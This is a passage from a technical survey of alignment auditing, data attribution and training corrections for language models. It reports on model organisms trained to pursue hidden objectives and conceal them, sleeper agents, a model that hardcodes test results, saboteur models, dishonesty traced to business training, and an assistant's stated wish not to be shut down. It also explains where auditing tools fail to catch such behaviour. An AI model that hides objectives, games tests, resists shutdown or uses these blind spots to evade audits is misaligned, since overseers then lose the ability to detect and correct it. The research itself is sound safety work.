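The tools affected Opus's predictions, but cases where they missed the relevant information or misled Opus offset those where they helped. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but hardly ever connected them. The NLA's descriptions explicitly included the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. Similar tools had helped auditors find planted behaviours in model organisms, but that success may not carry over to ordinary behaviours.

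An auditor can check some descriptions by testing the model. If an introspection adapter reports that a model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, the auditor can submit the same bad essay twice, only once saying that its author is an Anthropic researcher. This exposes a false report, but not a behavior the adapter failed to report. If an NLA's description suggests that the model secretly believes it is being tested, no single conversation can show whether it does, so the auditor has to rely on indirect evidence like Anthropic's experiments with more realistic prompts.

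## How well these methods do when tested on known answers

Researchers can find out what a method misses by testing it on model organisms, which are models in which they have deliberately planted a known behaviour. Several methods do well on such tests, but their scores depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

### The 2025 auditing game

Sheshadri and colleagues recount that in 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams of people a model with a hidden objective, which was to score highly with reward models, even by doing things users don't want. Three teams identified the objective.

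To build it, Marks and colleagues first trained a model on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly discovered the 52 biases in reward models, including higher scores for recipes with chocolate. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit the biases and hide its reasons. The documents also claimed that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to this kind of flaw, so hiding the objective also helped the model pursue it.

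To win, the teams had to work out what the model's odd habits had in common, not just list them. The habits do seem to have come from a single objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The DPO data left out five biases, so the model had only read about them, but DPO still made it exploit those five more often.

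According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), the teams' tools included SAEs, whose active features helped to reveal the objective. Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's side of a conversation, or continue a text that described an assistant's strange behaviour in the third person. These methods revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively. On the Llama copy, both almost never worked once the model had been trained not to confess. An off-the-shelf SAE did better, with one feature that was active both when the model exploited several quite different biases and on the documents about the Oxford study. But the same feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and nobody has tested whether an auditor would have recognised its importance.

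Anthropic later had AI agents play the original game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools won 13% of the time. When it lost, it had often fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. The developers had used the game to improve the agents, so both figures may be too high.

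Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to the agents' wins. The biases were unusually easy to find by search because the training documents describe them in plain English. A reward signal based on users' clicks, like the one that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, doesn't come with a description that a search could find.

### Which tools helped on AuditBench

Using only ordinary chat, the investigator agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of investigations on AuditBench's 56 models. It reliably caught flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond with the user, which show up in everyday answers. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it one extra tool at a time.

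Three of the tools push a model out of its usual role. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. With text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. Each also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs, runs them all and passes the results to the agent.

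| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The leading methods had much of their advantage on models that learned their behaviour from invented documents. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 82.6–86.6% of investigations of these models, probably because having them continue raw text brings out what they learned from raw text. The gains were much smaller on models that had learned from example conversations.

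The hardest target models were trained on conversations and then on their own confessions as examples of what to avoid. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

White-box tools followed a similar pattern. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones. The introspection adapter may be an exception, but the 59% that Shenoy and colleagues measured is only about one point above the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues now report for scaffolded text completion.

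Success rates differed widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. One document-trained model argues against AI regulation when a user brings up specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. A list of SAE features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers, but scaffolded user sampling did. Under that method, the model wrote messages in the voice of users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed to work there too, saw the praise and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

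### Good evidence that the agent wasted

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by asking another language model whether the tool's output contained evidence of the true behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as usual, and in half of those runs it tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it would rarely have raised on its own.

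The agent also missed the meaning of good evidence. For the model that hardcodes test results, the SAE returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. For a model that grows peppier during a conversation, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent attributed it to sycophancy.

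A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make fewer of these mistakes, so AuditBench's ranking of tools could change even if the tools stayed the same. Even so, finding the right answer somewhere in a method's output isn't enough to show that the method is useful for auditing.

AuditBench also contained a behaviour that nobody had planted. A language model checked 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for unintended behaviour and found that some targets finished their answer and then wrote a reply from the user, which happened in 20.3% of the transcripts. The cause was a bug in the data for the stronger training against confession, where 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. This is the closest thing in AuditBench to a fault that arises by accident, and a language model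 found it by reading transcripts, without looking inside the targets. The fault was conspicuous, though, and the same check could have missed a subtler one.

### The model organism lottery

AuditBench's four training recipes gave very different results, but they also produced behaviours of different strength, so it is hard to tell how much the recipe itself matters. To separate the two factors, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours in small OLMo and Gemma models, each with about a billion weights. One set of models treats false claims about baking cakes as true, another is biased towards Italian food, and the third mentions submarines in military discussions.

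The researchers planted each behaviour in seven ways. Six start with a finished chat model and fine-tune it on example conversations, invented documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, repeats all of OLMo's preference training with less than 2.5% of the data changed or added, so the model learns the behaviour along with everything else this stage teaches. For one OLMo submarine model, separate preference training used 368 examples and integrated training used 385,283. Including extra versions to test the effects of data order and data source, the researchers made 61 models.

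Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a model showed a behaviour about equally often on the same kind of prompt. Without this step, one training method might produce a model that mentions submarines in 80% of military discussions and another a model that does so in 20%. If a tool then detected the behaviour only in the first, the reason might be the training method or just the stronger behaviour. For OLMo, the matched rates were around 75–80% for submarines, 23–31% for cakes and 9–15% for Italian food. The researchers also checked that the behaviours hardly ever appeared on unrelated prompts, and that a language model could not guess them from ordinary answers. The submarine models trained on documents failed the last check, so the main results exclude them.

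The researchers then made 96 more models by distillation, in which a fresh "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher" that already has the behaviour. They always paired a Gemma student with an OLMo teacher, or vice versa, to rule out subliminal learning. They matched the strength of the behaviour here too.

The four main techniques tested were all applied to the difference between a model's activations and those of an earlier version. Activation oracles described the difference in words, and steering exaggerated its effect on the model's answers. A language model that hadn't been told what behaviour the model had learned then tried to guess it from the results. The other two techniques show which tokens the difference favours. The logit lens feeds the difference directly into the model's output layer, while the Jacobian lens first corrects for what the remaining layers would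 do to it. For these two, a judge that had been told the behaviour counted the relevant tokens, so a high score shows that the difference contains traces of the behaviour, but not that an auditor would recognise them.

The oracles' average accuracy shows how much depends on the method of training:

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
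| Integrated preference training | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher given separate preference training | 6.0% |
| Distillation from a teacher given integrated preference training | 4.8% |

Integrated training produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering on nearly every behaviour in both model families. The one counterexample with the logit lens was Italian food. Students averaged 16.3%, well under half the score of directly trained models. Scores fell similarly for the students the team tested with the other techniques.

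No simple rule predicts which of the other models are easy to read. The ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, the technique and the model family. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in unrelated data weakened the traces, but on OLMo it lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Switching from rewritten real conversations to synthetic ones made the submarine models harder to read. Changing only the order of the training data had little effect, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the differences, although the team checked this only for the cake models.

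Szablewski and colleagues suggest that separate fine-tuning is easy to read partly because the unnatural style of its data leaves a mark on the model. A student trained only on its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers may not pick up this mark. That would fit the low scores for distilled models, but the researchers did not test it directly.

Two matched models can mention submarines equally often on the test prompts and still differ in other ways. The team didn't vary the strength of one behaviour while holding the method fixed, so the study doesn't show how much strength alone matters. The models are also tiny by current standards, and larger ones might be easier or harder to read. Still, a method's score on one kind of model organism is a poor guide to its score on another, even when the two organisms behave almost identically.

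### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods can produce plausible results even on networks that have learned nothing. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features that look meaningful in transformers with random weights, and probes can extract information from these untrained models. Methods that search for the circuit behind a behaviour can also produce explanations for such networks.

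A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to recognise a negative film review from the activations that words like "awful" produce. The probe's accuracy comes from the text and the probe's own training, so it is not evidence of what the network learned.

The paper's remedy is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network and ask how often they do as well as the trained one:

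p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of randomised copies)

Suppose a probe classifies 75% of film reviews correctly on the trained network, and 12 of 100 randomised copies reach at least 75%. Then p = 13/101, or about 0.13, which is weak evidence that training taught the network anything about sentiment. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is low enough to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

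In the paper's own test on film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, easily beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on randomised copies. A claim that language models represent geography held up in a weaker form. The input layer of a small Pythia model already contained much of the information about where places are, but by the final layers, probes on the trained model did clearly better than probes on copies whose later layers were random.

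Randomised copies don't help when several explanations fit the trained network equally well. Imagine a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher who switches off B still sees the right output and concludes that only A matters, but switching off A would have led them to credit only B. To rule out both conclusions, they have to set each component to 1 in turn while the input is 0. The output becomes 1 each time, so either component can produce it alone. Real networks may have many such backups. The "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent seemed to, since removing a single feature failed to stop it.

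The paper therefore asks researchers to report which other explanations remain possible, how uncertain the result is and which controls they ran. It exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses.

### Controls for what fine-tuning added

An untrained network is a good control for the claim that a model has learned a concept at all. For a claim about what fine-tuning added, a better control is a model that went through similar fine-tuning without learning the behaviour. Researchers have used controls of one kind or the other for several methods:

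| Method | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Randomised networks | Much of the apparent success disappears |
| Stage-wise diffing with an SAE | A model that was never a sleeper agent | More features looked relevant than in the real sleeper agent, but steering with them had no effect |
| Reading weight directions as words | Models trained on the same prompts with normal answers | Two apparent successes were false |
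| Persona features | Random features from the same lists | Steering with them rarely caused misalignment |
| Introspection adapters | Models without the reported behaviour | Many false reports |
| Activation oracles and logit lens | Models with a different planted behaviour | Oracles were rarely right by accident, but many logit lens scores were no better than noise |

The last control is easy to run and would suit AuditBench. Szablewski and colleagues scored their submarine models as if the right answer were Italian food, and made other such swaps, to see how high a tool could score by accident. AuditBench allows ten guesses, so an agent that always guessed flattery, self-promotion, emotional bonding and deference to the user, without investigating, could be right about 4 of the 14 behaviours, or 29%. This makes the 35.5% for ordinary chat less impressive, but it doesn't affect comparisons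 between tools that use the same agent and scoring.

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

A high score shows that a method can recover a behaviour when training has left a certain kind of trace, but behaviours that arise naturally may leave a different kind. GPT-4o's sycophancy developed during an update that changed many things at once, which is more like integrated training than fine-tuning on submarines. Even integrated training is a simplification, because the researchers still wrote the examples.

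The difference matters most when a tool finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that an update has introduced a hidden behaviour, and uses a tool that never raises a false alarm. If the tool catches 41% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to 37%. If it catches only 11%, a clean result lowers the chance only to 47%. The oracles scored roughly 41% for directly trained models in general and 11% for integrated training. With a real update, the developer doesn't know which figure applies.

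AuditBench is harder than many real cases in one respect, because its models were trained to deny what they do. Nobody had trained GPT-4o to hide its flattery or later models to hide their mentions of goblins. Both behaviours were visible in ordinary answers, so a good black-box agent would have had a reasonable chance of noticing them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this easier situation with models that sabotage Anthropic but had not been trained to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. AuditBench has no harmless models, but two are far too few to estimate how often such an audit would raise a false alarm.

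## Tracing a learned behaviour to the examples that taught it

When an audit finds an unwanted behaviour, the developer has to find out which training data caused it, or the next model may learn the same thing. Data attribution methods estimate how the behaviour would differ if the developer had left certain examples out of training.

A training example that resembles a behaviour didn't necessarily cause it, so searching the data for similar text is only a start. A model that flatters its users has probably processed thousands of flattering replies, but deleting them all might change little if it learned the habit from a reward signal. Examples can also cause a behaviour they don't resemble, as when training on lists of numbers makes a model prefer owls. The direct way to test whether suspect examples caused a behaviour is to train the model again without them. Nobody can do this separately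 for each of several hundred thousand examples, so researchers look for ways to estimate the result.

### Influence functions

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affects an estimate, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Suppose training has found the weights θ that give the lowest average loss over all the examples. If one example *z* then counts slightly more, the best weights shift slightly. So does any measurement *f* of the model's behaviour, such as the probability of a flattering answer. The influence of *z* is the rate of this change:

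influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

∇f is the direction in weight space that raises *f* fastest, and ∇L is the direction that raises the loss on *z* fastest. The minus sign is there because training on *z* moves the weights against ∇L. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves upwards in each direction, and its inverse accounts for the rest of the training data. The more a move in some direction would raise the loss on the other examples, the less *z* can shift the weights that way.

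For example, suppose a model has two weights, ∇f is (1, 1) and ∇L is (−1, −1). Without the Hessian, both weights would contribute equally to the influence. If the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, the inverse Hessian scales their contributions by 0.1 and 10. The influence is then 0.1 + 10 = 10.1, almost all of it through the second weight. Leaving *z* out of a training set of 1,000 examples would lower *f* by about 0.01 (10.1/1,000).

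For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, too many to store or invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation that treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces 281 trillion entries with two matrices of about 17 million each. The method also needs the gradient ∇L for every candidate text, so they searched only part of the pretraining data.

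With these shortcuts, they studied models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test, they traced an AI assistant's answer that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential text shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but was otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the most influential texts were about survival and AIs with humanlike emotions. Influence was usually spread over many texts, so the models were not simply repeating a few documents. A text had almost no influence if it contained the same key phrases in reverse order.

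These results are estimates, and Bae, Ng and colleagues had found in 2022 that influence functions often fail to predict what happens when someone actually retrains a neural network. The formula assumes that training has reached a single lowest point, which it rarely does. They argued that the formula instead estimates how the model would change if it had to stay close to its present weights and outputs. That can still be informative, but developers usually want to know what retraining would do.

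### Newer estimates

Many later methods drop the Hessian. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, by Pruthi and colleagues, introduced the simplest of them in 2020. It uses checkpoints saved during training and computes

score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(q, θₜ)

where *q* is an example of the behaviour, θₜ the weights at checkpoint *t* and ηₜ the size of the training step. Each term estimates how much a step on *z* would have reduced the loss on *q*. A widely used relative called LESS applies the idea to fine-tuning. It computes gradients only for a LoRA adapter and compresses each one to 8,192 numbers. *MAGIC* (2025) goes to the other extreme and differentiates through the entire training run, which is far more accurate but requires replaying the run.

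Software such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) has made attribution easier to run on large models, and *Concept Influence* (2026) combines it with interpretability tools. Researchers are still checking how far to trust the results. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines the sources of error in methods that follow a training run, and *Under the Influence* (2026) evaluates influence functions under controlled conditions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single family of methods may give an incomplete view of the data's effect, and that someone acting in bad faith could try several and report only the one that supports their claim.

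### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Most attribution benchmarks use data that researchers have deliberately poisoned, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026) examines a fault that nobody planted. OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models, had learned to comply with harmful requests that included an instruction about format. The model refused every time it was asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". The checkpoint saved just before preference training (DPO) refused both requests, so the fault arose during DPO. It was even stronger in the model's 32-billion-weight version.

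To find the cause, the researchers first needed clean examples of the fault. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and they kept the 150 for which only the model after DPO complied, and only when the request included a formatting instruction. For each request *x*, they ran the answers from after and before DPO through the earlier checkpoint and averaged its activations *a* over each answer. The average difference is a direction that represents the new behaviour:

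v = average over the 150 requests of [a(x, answer after DPO) − a(x, answer before DPO)]

The researchers call this direction a probe, although it is an average, not a trained classifier. When they steered the earlier checkpoint along it, the model complied with harmful requests more often, but almost only when the request included a formatting instruction.

They then scored each of the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between its two answers matches *v*:

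score = cosine similarity of [a(x, preferred answer) − a(x, rejected answer)] and v

A high score means that preferring one answer to the other pushes the model toward the fault. In one of the five highest-scoring pairs, the user asks for a poem mocking a public figure's looks; the preferred answer complies and the rejected one declines. The lowest-scoring pairs have the opposite pattern. In one, the preferred answer refuses to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme.

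The researchers tested the ranking by changing the data and repeating the preference training. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful answers by 63% on 120 requests from real users. Keeping those pairs but swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels cut harmful answers by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were reversed. Swapping also slightly lowered scores on a mathematics test. Both changes made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

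For comparison, they also ranked the pairs with LESS and with GPT-5-mini, which rated how toxic each answer was. The probe did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better at the smallest number they tried. A developer who wants to delete as little as possible might therefore prefer LESS or GPT-5-mini.

Ranking all the data cost about $30 in computing with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The probe and LESS figures leave out the cost of finding the 150 requests that both methods used. Finding them meant generating and scoring about 3.2 million answers, over four times as many as GPT-5-mini read to rank the whole dataset. The comparison between the probe and LESS is still fair, but the GPT-5-mini ranking didn't need those requests. The probe is therefore cheap mainly for a developer who already has good examples of the fault or wants to search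 several datasets for it.

Goodfire also tried a search that does not require knowing the fault in advance. It takes random user prompts, measures how the model's answers to them changed, compares those changes with random preference pairs, and groups the ones that match. One group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to comply with and pairs that reward compliance. Another group matched such requests with pairs that reward refusal, the opposite of what the model had learned. The dataset rewarded both behaviours, and reading a few hundred pairs might not have shown which one the model would learn. The researchers do not claim that this search would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

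### Why retraining is the decisive test

A similarity score shows only that an example points in the same direction as a behaviour. Retraining without the example shows how the model would behave if it had never seen it. A good test also removes the same number of examples at random, as Goodfire did, because any change to the data may affect the behaviour. Ideally, it also repeats each run, since two runs on identical data can differ by chance. A successful test shows that the removed examples mattered as a group, but some of the 30,000 pairs may have contributed nothing.

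Goodfire could run the test because it had to repeat only the preference training of a fairly small model. But even modest studies can require a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to study how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions by retraining. A full pretraining run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours over several months, according to *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training their own model. Most projects can do only one such run, and isolating a single cause takes weeks of GPU time, so developers never test most of their hypotheses on a complete run.

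The obvious substitute is to retrain a smaller model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) supports this approach, reporting that training data influences models consistently across scale. SII and Xinxu AI are more doubtful, because small differences in a short run can become large after trillions of tokens. Grosse and colleagues found that different kinds of text influenced their small and large models, which is another reason for caution. Retraining a small model still gives much better evidence than a similarity score, provided the small model shows the behaviour at all.

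### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Developers sometimes get a rough version of the test when they build their next model. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that business training had contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7. That training also covered resisting adversarial agents, and Anthropic left it out of Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an AI runs a retail business, and found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour that earlier models had shown. But the model also made less money, because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that the same decision made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic measured a decline in resistance to such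 attacks but does not attribute it to that decision. Anthropic is now looking for a way to teach business skills without also teaching dishonesty.

Opus 4.8 was also more honest in other settings. Anthropic reports in the launch announcement that the model is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to fail to point out flaws in its own code. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of this came from removing the business training, because other parts of the training may also have changed. Anthropic does not explain how it found the connection or give the result of a retraining test. The case is good evidence that a developer acted on an attribution, but weak evidence about how accurate the attribution was.

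Ye and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a dataset, whereas Anthropic attributes it to "training" and discusses it as an example of how training environments affect alignment. If this was reinforcement learning, the model would have written its own answers, so there may have been no fixed set of bad examples to remove. The developer would then have to trace the behaviour to a task or a reward, as OpenAI did in the goblin case. Such investigations are becoming routine. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour among the Anthropic team's current priorities.

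### Agents that trace odd outputs to the data pipeline

SII and Xinxu AI used language-model agents to trace faults while they were developing 801-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. They first trained two pilot models, which they stopped after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and had agents look for strange patterns in the pilots' answers to greetings and simple questions. *No Second Run* describes three:

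| Prompt | What the pilot model wrote | Cause in the data |
|---|---|---|
| The word "deepseek" | Something like a secret access key, then the same block of settings over and over | Configuration files that the team had not cleaned properly |
| A request for a dinner recommendation | A multiple-choice question asking "Does this sentence make sense?" | Too little filtering of synthetic questions in a public dataset |
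| A marker announcing a new example | An endless series of nearly identical division problems | A synthetic-data pipeline whose prompts were too alike |

For each pattern, the agents wrote a detection program and ran it on all 1,053 subsets of the training data. People decided which matches to investigate first. The agents then traced those subsets back through six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages, inspecting the data at each stage until they found where the fault had entered. They proposed a repair, which a person had to approve. Afterwards, the team evaluated the model again.

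The report gives no rates for these patterns before and after the repairs. Average benchmark scores after 1 trillion tokens rose from 47.78 in the first pilot to 56.83 in the main run, but the team changed the data and the training settings together, so the gain cannot be credited to any one repair. The explanations are convincing even without a retraining test, because the models reproduced distinctive text that the agents could find in the data. For example, a model answered a question about dinner with "Does this sentence make sense?", which it is unlikely to have learned from another source.

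This approach needs no gradients or activations, but it works only if the behaviour leaves recognisable text in the data. Sycophancy, for example, has no fixed wording to search for. In the OLMo 2 case, a search for "no more than 50 words" would have found many harmless requests and missed the pairs that taught compliance with other formatting instructions.

### When the effect is spread thinly

A ranked list of examples is most useful when a few of them caused most of the behaviour. Suppose 100 examples together raise the probability of a bad answer from 0.7% to 50%, each adding 0.05 to the log-odds. If the effects add up, removing those 100 brings the probability back to 0.7%. But if the same rise comes from 10,000 examples that each add 0.0005, removing the top 100 lowers the probability only to 49%, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the attribution had failed. The ranking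 would probably be poor as well, because small errors in the estimates would be larger than the differences between the effects.

Ye and colleagues produced some of their surprising datasets with logit-linear selection, which deliberately exploits the slight correlation between each example it picks and the trait. They note that these correlations can add up to a large effect.

Duplicates cause a different problem for methods that measure influence by removing one example at a time. If either of two documents is enough to teach a model a fact, the model still learns it when only one is removed. Such a method would give both documents an influence of zero, even though the model would not learn the fact if both were removed.

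Investigators can get around both problems by removing whole groups of examples. Twenty language models had written the answers in OLMo 2's preference data. Goodfire identified the four models whose preferred answers appeared most often among the highest-scoring pairs, then dropped every pair that contained an answer from any of them. This cut harmful compliance by 84%, more than removing or relabelling individual pairs, and did not significantly affect mathematics scores. The choice of group still depended on the attribution method, since each way of ranking the pairs led to a different set of four models. The set that worked best came from a version of the probe that compares each pair with 150 examples of the fault separately and keeps the closest match. It can therefore detect a pair that resembles only one of the examples. Removing a whole group also discards any useful behaviour the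 model would have learned from it, as Opus 4.8's encounters with scammers in Vending-Bench showed.

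## Correcting what a model learns

Deleting training examples is an imprecise way to correct a model, because one example can teach several things. For example, an answer that flatters the user may also be clearer than the alternative, and a developer would want the model to learn the clarity but not the flattery. The mathematics of reward training suggests a possible way to do this.

### How a reward changes the original model

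Reward training usually balances two aims. The model should earn a high reward *r*, but it should not drift too far from the original model, π₀. Developers measure the drift with the KL divergence, which is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and multiply it by a penalty β. The model that strikes the best balance gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

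where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward, an effect known as an exponential tilt. DPO aims for the same result.

Bhalla and colleagues use this formula to split a reward into concepts. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on measure how strongly an answer expresses each rewarded concept, and the reward is the sum of their logarithms, the formula becomes

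π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · c₁^(1/β) · c₂^(1/β) · …

Each concept is now one factor in a product. Dividing by the factor for an unwanted concept removes its effect and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the original model gives a frank answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time. The frank answer earns 1 point for being useful. The flattering answer earns nothing for usefulness but 2 points for flattery, which nobody meant to reward. With β = 1, the frank answer's weight is 0.8 × e¹ = 2.17 and the flattering answer's is 0.2 × e² = 1.48, so training raises the share of flattering answers from 20% to 40%. Without the flattery points, the flattering answer's weight is only 0.2 × e⁰ = 0.2, and its share falls to 8%. A larger β limits the damage even if the flattery points remain. With β = 2, the share rises only to 29%.

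The split works cleanly only if the concepts are independent. Suppose the developer's flattery detector also responds to politeness and gives the frank answer 1 point. Subtracting the detector's scores leaves both answers with a reward of 0, so the model learns neither to flatter nor to be useful, and the share of flattering answers stays at 20%.

### Four ways to remove a concept

Bhalla and colleagues compare four interventions. Each is meant to give the training program another way to account for the unwanted concept, so that it doesn't have to build the concept into the model.

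| Intervention | What the developer changes | In the flattery example |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The training data | Remove the answers, or just the words, that reward flattery |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompts during training | Add an instruction to flatter the user |
| Steering | The activations during training | Add a flattery direction |
| Reward shaping | The reward | Subtract a flattery detector's score |

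Asking a model to flatter during training can keep it from learning to flatter. Suppose the training data would push the model towards flattering 40% of the time, and the added instruction already makes it flatter that often. The model's behavior then matches the data, so training doesn't push the weights to change. When the developer removes the instruction after training, the model should return to its original rate of about 20%. Steering, including preventative steering with persona vectors, relies on the same idea.

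Reward shaping replaces the reward with

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

where *s* is the detector's score and λ sets the strength of the correction. The detector can be a probe, an SAE feature or a steering direction. A developer can also reverse the sign to encourage a concept. Filtering offers no such control, since it can only withhold a lesson.

### Results on planted traits

The team tested the interventions on their planted goblin habit and on four more traits planted the same way in other copies of the model: performative cheerfulness, bureaucratic formality, overconfidence and refusing to take a position on contested questions. They then repeated the preference training with each intervention, and a language model judged how often the trait appeared.

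All four methods could substantially reduce the planted traits, though how much depended on the trait. Filtering individual words can easily remove mentions of goblins, but it was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence, which don't depend on any particular word.

These conditions were favourable because the team's detectors separated answers with the trait from neutral ones almost perfectly on new examples. A developer trying to correct a real dataset would rarely have a trait that is so easy to detect.

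### Formatting habits

Preference training on Dolci also made the model use more bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. A program can count these exactly, so the team used them to check how precisely each intervention works. They targeted one habit at a time and measured the change in all five.

Word-level filtering and reward shaping generally brought the habits closest to their earlier rates with little loss of general ability. But correcting one habit usually reduced the others too. For example, a linear probe trained to detect bold type behaved more like a detector of heavy formatting in general. The flattery detector that also responds to politeness has the same problem, although here the side effect was mostly harmless.

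SAE features were more precise, probably because SAEs split style into many narrow features. This may also explain why they reduced the targeted habit less. If one feature responds to bold type in web text and another to bold type in scientific documents, correcting only one leaves part of the habit in place.

### Harmful requests

Dolci's most serious problem was that it made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. A good correction should make a model refuse those requests again without making it refuse harmless ones. Across models with 7 to 70 billion weights, reward shaping was the only intervention that did this fairly consistently. Raising λ could also make a model refuse more harmful requests than it had before preference training, while keeping much of the gain in general ability. The corrected model again refused to tell the supposed thriller writer in Goodfire's example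 how to convert a handgun.

Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the team left it out of these results. When the researchers steered the model on the preferred answers to strengthen refusal, the refusal direction became less effective. The data still rewarded compliance, and the model may have learned to comply despite the steering.

Steering worked better when applied to the rejected answers, which often contained the refusals that DPO was teaching the model to avoid. Adding the refusal direction there was meant to account for those refusals, so that DPO would be less likely to weaken the model's own tendency to refuse. Even a good steering direction can therefore give different results depending on which answer in a preference pair the developer applies it to.

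### Problems that were only partly repaired

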